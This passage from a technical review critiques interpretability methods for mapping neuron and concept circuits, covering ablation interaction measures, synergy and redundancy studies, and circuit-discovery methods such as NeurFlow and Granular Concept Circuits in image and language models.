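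The confusion is understandable because adding and removing neurons give opposite results. Suppose two neurons are both needed. If we start with nothing and add them, neither contributes anything alone, but together they contribute 1, which is more than the sum of their separate contributions. If we start with the complete network and remove them, the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the single losses. Someone who thinks of the first case while running the second experiment will attach the labels backwards.

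Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, divides the joint effect by the sum of the single effects and interprets a ratio below 1 as redundancy. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, use an absolute value, which removes the sign:

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{|\Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

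In a separate test, they keep the sign and report $\Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j$, where $\Delta F$ is the change in the behaviour after an ablation. Positive damage corresponds to a negative change, so this quantity has the opposite sign to the interaction term.

| Measure | Neurons that add | Backups | Both needed | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction term | 0 | +1 | −1 | |
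| Pairwise ablation synergy, main formula | 0 | +1 | −1 | Positive is synergy, negative is redundancy |
| Pairwise ablation synergy, appendix formula | 0 | −1 | +1 | Positive is synergy, negative is redundancy |
| Ratio of joint effect to sum | 1 | Infinite | 0.5 | Below 1 is redundancy, above 1 is synergy |
| Additivity violation *ϵ* | 0 | 1 | 1 | No sign |
| Signed change from ablating a pair | 0 | −1 | +1 | Interaction |

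### Pairwise ablation synergy in language models

Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score how well a document matches a search query. To find groups of neurons that work together within a layer, they treated the neurons as players in a game, where each player prefers to be grouped with the three others it has the most synergy with. An algorithm then searched for groups that few sets of players would prefer to leave. They ablated a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning, which removes only what fine-tuning added.

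Running a joint ablation for every pair in a layer would be too expensive, so they estimate the synergy from a second derivative:

$$\phi(i,j) \approx -\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial a_i\, \partial a_j}\; \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$$

This works well if the score depends on the product of the two activations. It fails for the saturated sum because the output is flat when both activations are 1. The second derivative there is 0, although the true interaction term is +1.

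Groups built this way had an average pairwise synergy of 0.09 to 0.16 across the three models and three scoring tasks, though this result is partly circular because the algorithm chose the groups for their synergy. Random groups were close to 0, and groups found by *k*-means, which clusters neurons with similar activations, ranged from −0.23 to −0.13. Groups based on a different measure, which combines the correlation of two neurons' activations with the difference between their output weights, scored between 0.01 and 0.10.

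Chowdhury and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the circularity. They ablated each group and measured how much performance fell on search queries from other datasets. It fell by 0.10 to 0.17 for the synergy groups, 0.02 to 0.04 for clusters of similar neurons and at most 0.02 for random groups. The comparison with clusters is not quite fair, because the synergy groups range from two neurons to more than 150, while the clusters have 20 to 45. But the random groups were matched in size to the synergy groups, so their smaller loss suggests that the method does find neurons that matter.

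It is much less clear whether the neurons matter because of their interactions. Chowdhury and colleagues compute the score by applying the final scoring weights to the running vector immediately after the layer they are studying, rather than at the end of the model. Each neuron adds to that vector its activation times a fixed column of the down projection, and the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so the score has one separate term for each neuron. Ablating a neuron changes only its own term, so by this definition the interaction between any two neurons in a layer is exactly zero, and so is the second derivative. The reported values are not zero, so the experiments must have included something that the formula omits, such as a normalisation step before the scoring weights or ablations in several layers at once. Because of this mismatch and the conflicting signs, we cannot tell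 from the reported numbers whether the groups contain backups or neurons that are all needed.

Chowdhury and colleagues also follow groups from one layer to the next, using a measure of influence that multiplies a source neuron's average activation by the absolute size of its weights to the target. Absolute weights hide inhibition differently from clipping, because they count it as excitation. As printed, the formula includes the weights from the running vector to the next layer's neurons but omits the down projection from the source neurons to that vector. Their finding that most groups vanish from one layer to the next depends on this measure.

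### Joint effects below the sum in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on about 100 million records of gene activity in single cells. It treats genes as tokens, much as a language model treats words. The units are features from sparse autoencoders, not neurons, and the effects are changes in features in later layers.

In an earlier study of 20 pairs of features, Kendiukhov found a median ratio of 0.74, meaning that ablating two features together had about three quarters of the sum of their separate effects. The new study tested eight sets of three, and the mean ratio for features from the same biological pathway fell to 0.59. Of 5,000 affected features, 94.1% showed a joint effect below the sum and only 0.14% showed one above it. Ablating the third feature after the other two usually added very little. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively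 redundant, with each feature carrying much the same information.

That conclusion does not follow from a ratio below 1. If the features were copies that could replace each other, the first ablations would do little and the last would do the most damage, so the ratio would be above 1. According to the table, the joint effect should be smaller than the sum of the individual effects when all the components are needed.

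A chain of influence would produce the same pattern. Suppose feature A contributes 3 to an output, but only by raising feature B, which contributes 7. Ablating A lowers the output by 3, ablating B lowers it by 7, and ablating both also lowers it by 7. The interaction term is −3, and its size is the part of A's effect that passes through B. Each of Kendiukhov's sets has one feature in layer 0, one in layer 5 and one in layer 11, mostly from the same pathway, so some of them may well lie on such a chain. Measuring the directed influence between the three features would show whether they do.

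The choice of measure may also explain much of the result. Kendiukhov expresses each effect as Cohen's *d*, an average change divided by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the change from cell to cell, the ratio falls below 1 even when independent effects add. For example, if two independent effects each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 1 for each. Together they have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so *d* is 1.41 and the ratio is 0.71. For three such effects the ratio is 0.58. These figures are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. However, it is unclear from the description which standard deviation was used, and the objection does not apply if it was that of the activations themselves across cells.

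### Tests of additivity

Scores for individual neurons are easiest to use if the effects of different neurons add up. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do for neurons that affect whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. The behaviour they measured, $F$, is the gap between the model's average score for words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and its average score for words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". In each of four models, they ablated each of the 105 pairs of the 15 neurons that ranked highest individually.

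| Model | Average effect of one neuron on *F* | *ϵ*, neurons in the same layer | *ϵ*, neurons in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In Qwen3-4B, the effects of two neurons were additive to within about 2%, but this figure covers only pairs where at least one neuron had a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the departure from additivity was about four times as large for neurons in different layers as for neurons in the same layer. The test was uninformative for the last two models because the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, and dividing one noisy number by another can give almost any value. Interaction terms are especially vulnerable to this because they combine the errors of three measurements and are often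 close to zero.

Two neurons in the same layer can interact in their effects on the output, even though ablating one does not change the other's activation. For example, if both feed a later neuron that saturates, either one can compensate for the loss of the other. Liu and colleagues argue that additivity within a layer is exact because each neuron computes its activation from the layer's input, but this follows only if everything after the layer is linear. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the 15 neurons were in layer 31, the last one, where almost nothing nonlinear remains. A low figure is expected there, so the result for that model is little guide to the middle layers.

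They also measured the signed term for pairs of neurons in different layers and combined the results over 16 prompts. They report a negligible "coherent" interaction among the most important neurons, but an interaction that is positive on some prompts and negative on others could cancel out in this total.

### The cost of pairs and larger groups

Measuring directed influence takes much less computation than measuring the interaction term. Ablating one source shows the change in every later unit in a single run, so *n* runs are enough to measure all the pairs for *n* sources. Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer and recorded the effects on all the features in three later layers. This took 17.7 hours on a laptop, with 20 cells for each feature, and produced 1,393,850 edges above the chosen threshold.

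Measuring the interaction term requires a separate run for each pair. The 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B form about 103 million pairs and 490 billion sets of three. A short list of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, which is feasible to test. It also has about 1.3 million sets of three, which is barely feasible when each set has to be run on hundreds of sentences.

But the short list tends to leave out backups because it is based on single ablations. To find them with less compute, a researcher can ablate the low-scoring neurons in random groups of, say, 100. If ablating a group does much more damage than the sum of its members' scores, the researcher can split the group in half and repeat until they find the responsible neurons.

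Testing pairs can also miss interactions that involve more neurons. For three neurons, the interaction term subtracts everything that single neurons and pairs already explain:

$$I(i,j,k) = D(i,j,k) - D(i,j) - D(i,k) - D(j,k) + D(i) + D(j) + D(k)$$

If any one of three neurons is enough for a behaviour, ablating one or two of them does no damage, so all the pairwise terms are 0 and only the three-way term is +1. Measuring the three-way term takes seven ablations. The collapse of Llama-3.2-1B is a real example. Ablating any two of its four critical neurons did little damage, so testing only pairs would have missed the collapse.

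### Directed simplicial complexes

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) proposes a directed simplicial complex, which can represent the effects of groups of neurons. Besides the edges of an ordinary circuit diagram, which each join two neurons, it contains triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A triangle (A, B, C) records that suppressing A and B together changes C.

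The number of possible relations between one group of neurons and another grows too quickly to test them all. Each neuron can be in the first group, the second or neither, which gives about $3^N$ possibilities for *N* neurons, or 6,561 for eight hidden neurons and more than 10⁹⁵ for 200. Bleher reduces the number by testing a triangle only if all three of its edges are already in the complex, and a tetrahedron only if all its triangles are. If at most *k* neurons are suppressed at once, the number of candidates grows roughly as $N^{k+1}$. For 200 neurons and *k* = 2, that is still about 8 million triangles.

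To suppress a neuron, Bleher gradually changes the network's input until the neuron's activation reaches zero. The network can produce every combination of activations along the way, so this avoids the misleading values that zero ablation can create. But changing the input affects all the layers, so an edge no longer shows that one neuron influences another. It can even run from a later neuron to an earlier one that it cannot affect. In the small hand-built networks that Bleher studied, only 33–50% of edges ran from a neuron to one that it feeds directly. Established methods for finding circuits kept all of these direct edges in 26 of 32 comparisons.

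The networks had seven or eight hidden neurons and sorted points in a plane into four quadrants. Bleher compared hand-built versions, whose workings are fully known, with trained ones. The complexes of the trained networks were far larger, with up to 365 components, compared with at most 23 for the hand-built ones. Some reached dimension four, meaning that suppressing four neurons together changed a fifth. But untrained networks with random weights gave complexes of comparable size. In one of the two designs, five of the 12 complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. Bleher concludes that the size and dimension of a complex do not show that its structure was learned.

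A triangle doesn't show an interaction as the interaction term defines it, either. The test checks only whether suppressing A and B together changes C, and does not compare this with the effects of suppressing each one alone, so two neurons whose effects on C simply add would pass. The method also misses the clearest joint computation in one of the hand-built networks, where one neuron detects points on the right, another detects points in the upper half, and a third is active only when both are. Moving a point to the left suppresses the first neuron without affecting the second, so the method finds no edge between them and therefore never tests the triangle.

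The comparison with untrained networks would also be useful for ordinary circuits. Neurons influence each other in any network with nonzero weights, and normalised scores such as those of Kwon and colleagues or Cao and colleagues add up to 1 whether or not the network has learned anything. Running the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights would show how strong an edge has to be before it is worth explaining.

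## Building concept circuits in image classifiers

Researchers traced the first concept circuits by hand in image classifiers, so automated methods can be tested on whether they find the same circuits. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, using the car detector that Olah and colleagues had traced in InceptionV1.

The method takes a set of example images and a number *k*, and returns a circuit of *k* neurons in each layer. It scores every pair of neurons in adjacent layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's response, averaged over the images. It selects the *k* neurons in the first layer with the highest total scores, then the *k* neurons in the next layer with the highest scores from those, and so on. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting each layer's neurons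 to fit the current choices in the neighbouring layers, until the circuit stops changing.

With *k* = 5 and 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, the method found the car neuron, the window, wheel and car-body neurons that feed it, and other neurons that respond to cars. This is good evidence that the method can find a circuit with clear parts, but most concepts have no hand-traced circuit to compare with.

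### A network with known concepts

Rajaram and colleagues trained a network on concepts they chose. They placed pictures from two classes on a plain background to make combined classes such as "tabby-pajama" and "sportscar-loafer", then fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise 20 of these pairs, built from ten kinds of object. The network can solve the task by detecting each object separately and combining the results, so blocking the circuit for "tabby" should affect every class that contains a tabby cat and no others.

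Blocking a circuit meant setting its neurons in the first layer to zero and letting the change reach only its neurons in the second layer, while all other second-layer neurons kept their normal activations. This had little effect on accuracy when the circuit's neurons were chosen at random or by the size of their weights. Blocking circuits made of the most active neurons had a clear effect, and blocking circuits chosen by attribution had a much larger one. The difference between the last two suggests that some neurons are very active on a concept but contribute little to the answer.

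The poor result for weights seems to conflict with the comparison by Cao and colleagues, in which weights did nearly as well as gradients in the same architecture, GoogLeNet. This may be because Cao and colleagues looked at the weights into a single target neuron. Without a target, the size of a weight has no connection to the concept the researcher is looking for.

When Rajaram and colleagues blocked the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that contained a loafer, so it still recognized the loafer but not the car. Few experiments on concept circuits separate two concepts this cleanly, although the images make it easier because the objects never overlap and each one appears with several different other objects, unlike bees and flowers in ordinary photographs.

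A test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, used more natural images. CLIP can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if the picture also contains the words "green traffic light". Rajaram and colleagues used 50 images to find a circuit that detects text, then removed it by cutting only 6% of the connections in one layer. Accuracy on misleading images of this kind rose from 3% to 87%.

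They say their method's main limitation is that it uses the same number of neurons, *k*, in every layer. If a concept depends on two neurons in one layer and thirty in the next, no single value of *k* fits both.

### Concepts without neurons

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) also connect concepts across layers, but each concept is a pattern of activation across a whole layer rather than a neuron. They divide each image into segments by clustering the network's activations, starting at the highest layer and subdividing the segments at each lower one. Then they pass the segments back through the network, cluster the segments from all images of a class, and take the centre of each cluster as a concept.

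To connect two concepts, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate segments of the earlier concept from random images, which gives them a direction in the earlier layer's activations. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments for which a small step in that direction brings the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. A weight of 0.9 means the step helps on nine segments out of ten, but the weight doesn't measure how much it helps on each.

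In 50 classes from ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used to train most of these classifiers, suppressing the concepts lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions did. Random directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat. A cluster's centre is an average of real activations, so it includes whatever the images have in common, while a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most of what the network uses.

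Kowal and colleagues also used the diagrams to study why ResNet50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars were close to concepts from the tricycle diagram. From the second of the four layers onwards, the background and the folding hood were closer to rickshaw concepts, which may explain the error. They did not suppress the hood concept to see whether the classification changed.

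These concepts do not correspond to particular parts of the network, so Kwon and colleagues object that it is difficult to say exactly where a concept emerges. It is also unclear which neurons to ablate to remove it. NeurFlow and Granular Concept Circuits both go back to studying neurons.

### NeurFlow: working backward from a class

NeurFlow builds one circuit for each class. To make a circuit for "bee", Cao and colleagues collect photographs that the network classifies as bees. They cut each photograph into patches at its full size, half its width and height, and a quarter of its width and height. With windows that overlap by half, each photograph gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches, so the roughly 2,500 patches for a class come from only about 42 photographs.

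The search starts at the output neuron for "bee". The method finds this neuron's core concept neurons in the previous layer, does the same for each of those neurons, and continues down to the earliest layer under study. The parameter *τ*, normally 16, limits the number of core concept neurons per target, not per layer. Sixteen neurons with 16 core concept neurons each could bring in 256 neurons one layer down and 4,096 in the layer below that, more than the 2,048 channels in a late block of ResNet50. Many targets share core concept neurons, so the real numbers are lower, but a circuit with *τ* = 16 can still be large in its lower layers.

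Cao and colleagues next divide each neuron's 50 top patches into what they call semantic groups. They describe each patch by the average activation of each channel in a layer, so two patches are similar if the network responds to them similarly, even if a person would see no resemblance. They then group the patches by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.

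The method tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. For each patch, this score compares the average distance to its own cluster with the distance to the nearest other cluster. If these distances are 2 and 8, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The search starts at two clusters because the score isn't defined for one. Every neuron therefore gets at least two semantic groups, even if all its top patches show petals, so the number of groups is not a good measure of how polysemantic a neuron is.

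A second round of clustering, this time across neurons, can put such groups back together by merging similar semantic groups from different neurons. Neurons with a semantic group in the same cluster form a neuron group.

The weight between two neuron groups is the sum of the weights between their members:

$$W(G, H) = \sum_{s \in G} \; \sum_{(a,\,j) \in H} w_j(a, s)$$

Here $G$ is the earlier group and $H$ is the later one. The term $w_j(a,s)$ is the signed, normalised weight from neuron $s$ to neuron $a$, calculated on the semantic group $j$ that places $a$ in $H$. For example, if $G$ has two neurons, $H$ has one, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.2, the group edge is 0.5.

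Summing the weights can cancel opposite effects. If two earlier neurons have weights of 0.3 and −0.3, the edge is 0, so the two groups can look unconnected although both neurons strongly affect the later one. A large group can also outrank a small one whose members matter more. For example, ten neurons with weights of 0.05 add up to 0.5, more than one neuron with a weight of 0.4. Cao and colleagues intend this, since they want the edge to predict how much the whole group affects the target.

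### Keeping or masking the circuit

Cao and colleagues tested the circuits on 50 random classes in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They masked either every neuron except the core concept neurons or only the core concept neurons. They ran each test on single layers and on all layers from the classifier down to a chosen one, and repeated it with the same number of random neurons.

Masking the core concept neurons always lowered accuracy more than masking random neurons. The difference was largest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, close to the output, where masking the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to 0 while masking random neurons had very little effect. Keeping only the core concept neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

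The retained network's accuracy depended on *τ*, the number of core concept neurons per target. With 4 or 8, accuracy fell further and the results varied between the two networks. With 20 or 24, tested on ten classes, the loss of accuracy was negligible and the two values gave nearly the same results. A value of 16 is thus a compromise between keeping the diagram small enough to read and preserving the network's accuracy.

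These results would be weaker than they look if the test images all belonged to the class in question. A network that keeps the neurons for "bee" and loses those that support the other 999 classes may label every photograph "bee", which would be correct for every bee. Testing it on photographs of flies and of flowers without insects would show whether it can still distinguish bees from other things.

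Cao and colleagues also checked whether the circuits had left out important neurons. They added 50% more neurons to the retained set, choosing those with the highest NeuronMCT scores for the output. This made almost no difference in ResNet50. In GoogLeNet, it raised performance by 25% in one layer, in the most severe version of the test. They conclude that the method ensures completeness when *τ* is large enough. However, this test would not detect backup neurons, which add nothing while the neurons they can replace are working. Masking the circuit is a better test for backups, and the near-total loss at layer 5a suggests that few exist there.

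### The bee case

The most developed use of NeurFlow is on photographs that ResNet50 wrongly classifies as bees. Kim and colleagues had reported in 2024, based on keywords in image captions, that the network associates bees with flower petals. But a keyword's frequency in the captions of misclassified images shows only a correlation, so Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether the petals affected the classification.

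Three groups of neurons were found in layer4.2, the last block of ResNet50, and named "pink petals", "green background" and "bee". A group's response to an image is the geometric mean of its neurons' activations, each divided by that neuron's highest activation on the patches. This mean is high only if all the neurons are active. Five neurons at 0.8 give 0.8, but if one falls to 0.001, the result is 0.21. Because one outlier matters so much, the mean includes only the five neurons closest to the group's centre.

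Most of the wrongly classified images scored high for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues masked the neurons in those groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer classified the images as bees. Masking random neurons changed very little. The network's mistakes therefore depended on neurons that are active on petals and leaves, which the captions alone could not have shown. The green background was also a new finding, and it fits a pattern in Kowal and colleagues' diagrams, where the concepts in the final layers usually reduce to about two per class, one for the object and one for the background.

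Random neurons are a weak control here because the 16 core concept neurons in this layer were selected for their influence on the "bee" output. Masking almost any group of them should affect the answer, whatever the group's label. A more informative test would mask the "bee" group and then the petal group, using photographs of bees without flowers and flowers without bees. If the labels are right, each group should matter mainly for one kind of photograph.

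Cao and colleagues also tested the labels by masking each group and finding the images in which the score for "bee" fell the most. These images showed petals for the petal group and greenery for the green group, which they take as confirmation. But in ResNet50, only an average over each channel and a linear classifier come after layer4.2, so the fall in the score is the sum of each masked neuron's average activation times its weight. If two neurons have average activations of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.4, masking them lowers the score by 2.3. On an image where both are inactive, the score doesn't change.

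The images with the largest fall are therefore close to those that activate the group most, which were already used to name the group. The search even included the patches that Cao and colleagues used to define the concepts. They report consistent results in other layers, where the check is less circular because nonlinear steps follow.

### Granular Concept Circuits: working forward from an image

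NeurFlow finds only neurons that contribute to a class. Kwon and colleagues wanted circuits for anything the network represents in an image, including things that do not affect the predicted class. Their method, Granular Concept Circuits, starts from one image and works forward through the layers.

The method first compares each neuron's activation on the image with its activations on all the other images in the dataset. If the activation is in the top 1%, the neuron becomes the root of a new circuit. Kwon and colleagues then set each root to zero and measure how much the activations in the next layer fall. The root's Neuron Sensitivity Score for a neuron in that layer is that neuron's share of the total fall. They set the cut-off using a statistical method for rare events, so that only unusually high scores pass.

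A connection also has to pass a test of meaning. The Semantic Flow Score is the overlap between the images that most activate the source and those that most activate the target:

$$S_{SF} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}_{src} \cap \mathcal{S}_{tgt}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{src}|}$$

If the source and target neurons each have a list of 50 top images and 15 images appear on both lists, the score is 0.3. The score must be at least the average for all neurons in the target layer. When a target passes both tests, the method adds an edge and treats the target as a new source. It continues until no more connections pass.

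Each root gives its own circuit, so one image can have many. For a photograph of a scoreboard, Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits in ResNet50 and described the three they show as sky, flags and a clock. For a peacock, one circuit goes from general blue tones to scaly blue textures and then to blue patterns on decorated objects. The method can also find circuits that several images share. Photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans shared a circuit for wheels, which a method that starts from a single class output would be less likely to find.

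### What ablating the circuits shows

Kwon and colleagues ablated the circuits for 100 ImageNet photographs and measured the average logit, the network's raw score for a class. For comparison, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random from the whole network and the same number from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing ablated | Circuits ablated | Random neurons ablated | Neurons outside the circuits ablated |
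|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In all four networks, ablating the circuits lowered the class logit the most, although the difference from ablating random neurons was much smaller in MobileNetV3 than in the two ResNets. A lower logit doesn't always mean a wrong answer, because the scores for other classes may fall too. For three vision transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Ablating the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while ablating random neurons lowered it to 72.8%.

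Part of this difference may come from how active the neurons are. The circuits start from neurons that are unusually active on the image, while a random sample includes many inactive ones, and setting those to zero changes nothing. Rajaram and colleagues controlled for this by also testing the most active neurons, and removing those did far more damage than removing random ones. The table has no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the edges rather than from the neurons being active.

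Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are both faithful and complete, but their control does not test faithfulness. That test requires ablating everything outside the circuits, and the control ablates only as many neurons outside as there are inside. If the circuits contain 5% of the neurons, the control ablates a different 5% and leaves 95% of the network untouched. The result shows that the circuits matter more than an equal number of other neurons, but not whether they could do the task alone.

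The logit also doesn't test the method's main claim, that each circuit represents one concept, because it shows only that the neurons matter to the class score. To test whether the clock circuit represents clocks, one would have to ablate it alone and check whether the network gets worse at recognising clocks but not flags.

The results changed little when Kwon and colleagues lowered the cut-off for the sensitivity score to include more connections. In ResNet50, the logit after ablation was 6.41 with a cut-off at the 95th percentile, 6.60 at the 90th and 6.92 at the 70th, but 10.42 at the 80th. They suggest that only a small part of the network responds to any one image, so a lower cut-off mostly adds redundant neurons.

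### Testing the edges

Kwon and colleagues removed edges from the last block of ResNet50 one after another, starting with those that had the highest sensitivity scores, and performance fell steadily. When they added edges in the same order, performance rose. The scores therefore contain information about which edges matter.

Kwon and colleagues ran the same test on Rajaram and colleagues' method, which produced slightly steeper curves. A steeper curve means that the first edges removed caused more of the drop, so the gradient scores ranked the edges a little better than actual ablations did. The ablation scores measure only an edge's effect on the next layer, as a share of the source's total effect, so an edge can score high even when that total is small. This may explain why the gradient scores did better, even if gradients are only a quick estimate of ablation. Kwon and colleagues reply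 that their circuits cover individual concepts instead of a whole class, and that removing all their edges caused a larger total drop.

They also used the circuits to study a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 had classified as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit associated with soccer-ball images raised the "schipperke" score more than zeroing any other circuit they found in the last block. Doubling the activations of a circuit associated with black objects also raised the score. Both results support the same explanation of the error, and both are more direct evidence than the pictures. However, they tested only one image here and do not report how often the procedure explains an error.

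### Do people agree with the circuits?

Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people to judge the circuits. On average, participants rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts, and 4.45 for how well circuits shared by several images represented all of those images. Kwon and colleagues think relevance scored lowest because the circuits include backgrounds as well as the main subject. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC.

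The high agreement on connections results partly from how the method selects them. It draws an edge only if two neurons share more top images than average, and participants judge the edge by looking at top images. Neurons that share images will look related whether or not the network uses one to compute the other. A useful control would show people pairs of neurons with the same overlap but no influence on each other. If they rated those pairs just as highly, the ratings would reflect the selection by shared images rather than the circuits.

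The filter may also be easy to pass. Suppose each neuron has a list of 50 top images from a set of 50,000. Two unrelated neurons would then share an average of only 0.05 images. If most pairs in a layer are unrelated, the layer's average will also be close to zero, so one shared image could be enough to pass. The concept can also drift, because the method compares each neuron only with the one before it. Neuron B may share some images with neuron A and others with neuron C, while A and C have none in common. In a circuit that begins with round shapes in a photograph of a cauliflower, the top images change from balls, flowers and hot air balloons to a turtle shell and cherry tomatoes. The label "round" fits them all, but a person chose it after seeing the whole chain.

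A more serious problem is that the filter tends to remove connections that combine simple concepts into new ones. In the car circuit, neurons for windows and wheels feed a neuron for whole cars. Close-up views of wheels may not be among the images that most activate a car neuron, so requiring shared images could remove this kind of connection. The requirement favours connections that pass a concept along, such as those from blue tones to blue textures.

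Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that some strong connections may be hard to interpret even after filtering, because the sensitivity score reflects how the network works and not how people think. They note that a single concept can be spread over several circuits, especially when the cut-offs are strict. They measure one neuron at a time because testing every combination would take too long.

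### How far to trust the labels

Both methods name each node from the images that activate it most, and such a name can leave out most of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of 50 patches of petals and 4 on each of 1,000 patches of leaves. Its top 50 patches are all petals, so its label is "petal". But its total activation is 500 on petals and 4,000 on leaves, so almost 90% of it comes from leaves. If a researcher ablates the neuron and the score for "bee" falls, the fall may be due to losing the neuron's response to leaves. Cao and colleagues say future versions should include a wider range of activations, as some other labelling methods already do.

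The label also depends on which images the researcher looks at. A NeurFlow label for a bee circuit comes from about 42 photographs, and several of the top 50 patches can be overlapping parts of the same photograph. In those photographs, pink curved surfaces are nearly always petals. The same neuron might respond equally well to pink fabric, but the bee photographs would not show that. Running the neuron on all of ImageNet would. A different set of bee photographs could also change which neurons enter the circuit, a problem that *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses with stability guarantees.

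Automatic labelling adds a further source of error. Cao and colleagues give the patches from a neuron group to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, and prompt it to describe their common features in one or two sentences. The instructions allow it to ignore patches that don't fit. To explain how a concept forms, they also give GPT-4o patches from the most strongly connected groups in the layer below, and it matches their features with those of the higher group.

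The prompt for this second task states that each group of images has a common feature and that the lower-level features combine to form the higher one, but a researcher would want to test whether this is true. The prompt allows GPT-4o to answer that it finds no match, but also tells it that it can combine simple features to make one, such as several curves into a circle. With enough colours, edges and curves to choose from, GPT-4o could write a fluent explanation for almost any pair of groups. Cao and colleagues show an example for "great white shark" and judge the descriptions correct, but they do not report a score. They could measure the problem by giving GPT-4o groups from unrelated circuits and counting how often it still explains how one forms the other.

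Editing images gives stronger evidence for a label than looking at more images. If a group detects petals, painting over the petals in a photograph should lower its activation, but painting over the bee should not. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use edits of this kind to build circuits for vision transformers. They use photographs in which software has replaced the main object with plausible background. The original and edited images form a matched pair, like the sentences with singular and plural subjects.

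Żukowska and colleagues also criticise earlier circuits for image models because they show which neurons matter but not how information moves between them. NeurFlow and Granular Concept Circuits both have weighted edges, so the criticism is unfair as a description of their diagrams, but it is a reasonable objection to most of the tests, which mask whole neurons. Masking a polysemantic neuron removes all its connections at once, whereas cutting one connection can remove the neuron's contribution to "petal" and keep its contribution to "wing", as long as the two go to different later neurons.

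Their method tests connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from the edited image, and drops the connection if the class score barely changes. They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. However, the connections run between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and an MLP block with thousands of neurons is too large to label with a single concept.

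## Building neuron circuits in language models

Building a circuit takes the same steps in a language model as in an image classifier, but token positions and attention make each step harder.

### What changes in a transformer

A neuron in a language model counts as a separate node at each token, whereas a channel in an image classifier is a single node wherever its pattern occurs in the picture. A 20-token question to Llama-3.1-8B therefore has about 9.2 million candidate nodes (459,000 neurons at each of 20 tokens), compared with 2,048 in the last block of ResNet50.

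Attention also makes it harder to tell what a neuron responds to. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found the passages that activated them most, and used gradients to calculate how much of each activation came from nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token. Labels usually come from the words around a neuron's strongest activations, so they can leave out text that the neuron depends on or affects.

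Most circuits in this section have no nodes for attention. Arora and colleagues score neurons and edges with RelP, which holds the attention weights fixed. Their circuits can therefore show that information passed from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier word.

Finally, researchers have to decide which output to explain. A bee circuit starts from the output neuron for "bee". A language model has a score for every possible next token, and there may be no matched sentence that provides a wrong answer for comparison. Arora and colleagues start from the sum of the model's five highest scores. But a neuron that raises the score for "Austin" by 1 and lowers the score for "Texas" by 1 has no effect on this sum, even though it makes the model more likely to output "Austin". A neuron that raises all five scores equally looks important but does not change how likely the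 five tokens are relative to one another.

### The "Texas" circuit

The best-known example uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model presumably works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. The word "Texas" is not in the question, so if the model takes this intermediate step, the step should be visible inside the network. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a circuit in a Claude model, using learned features as nodes. Arora and colleagues looked for one in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

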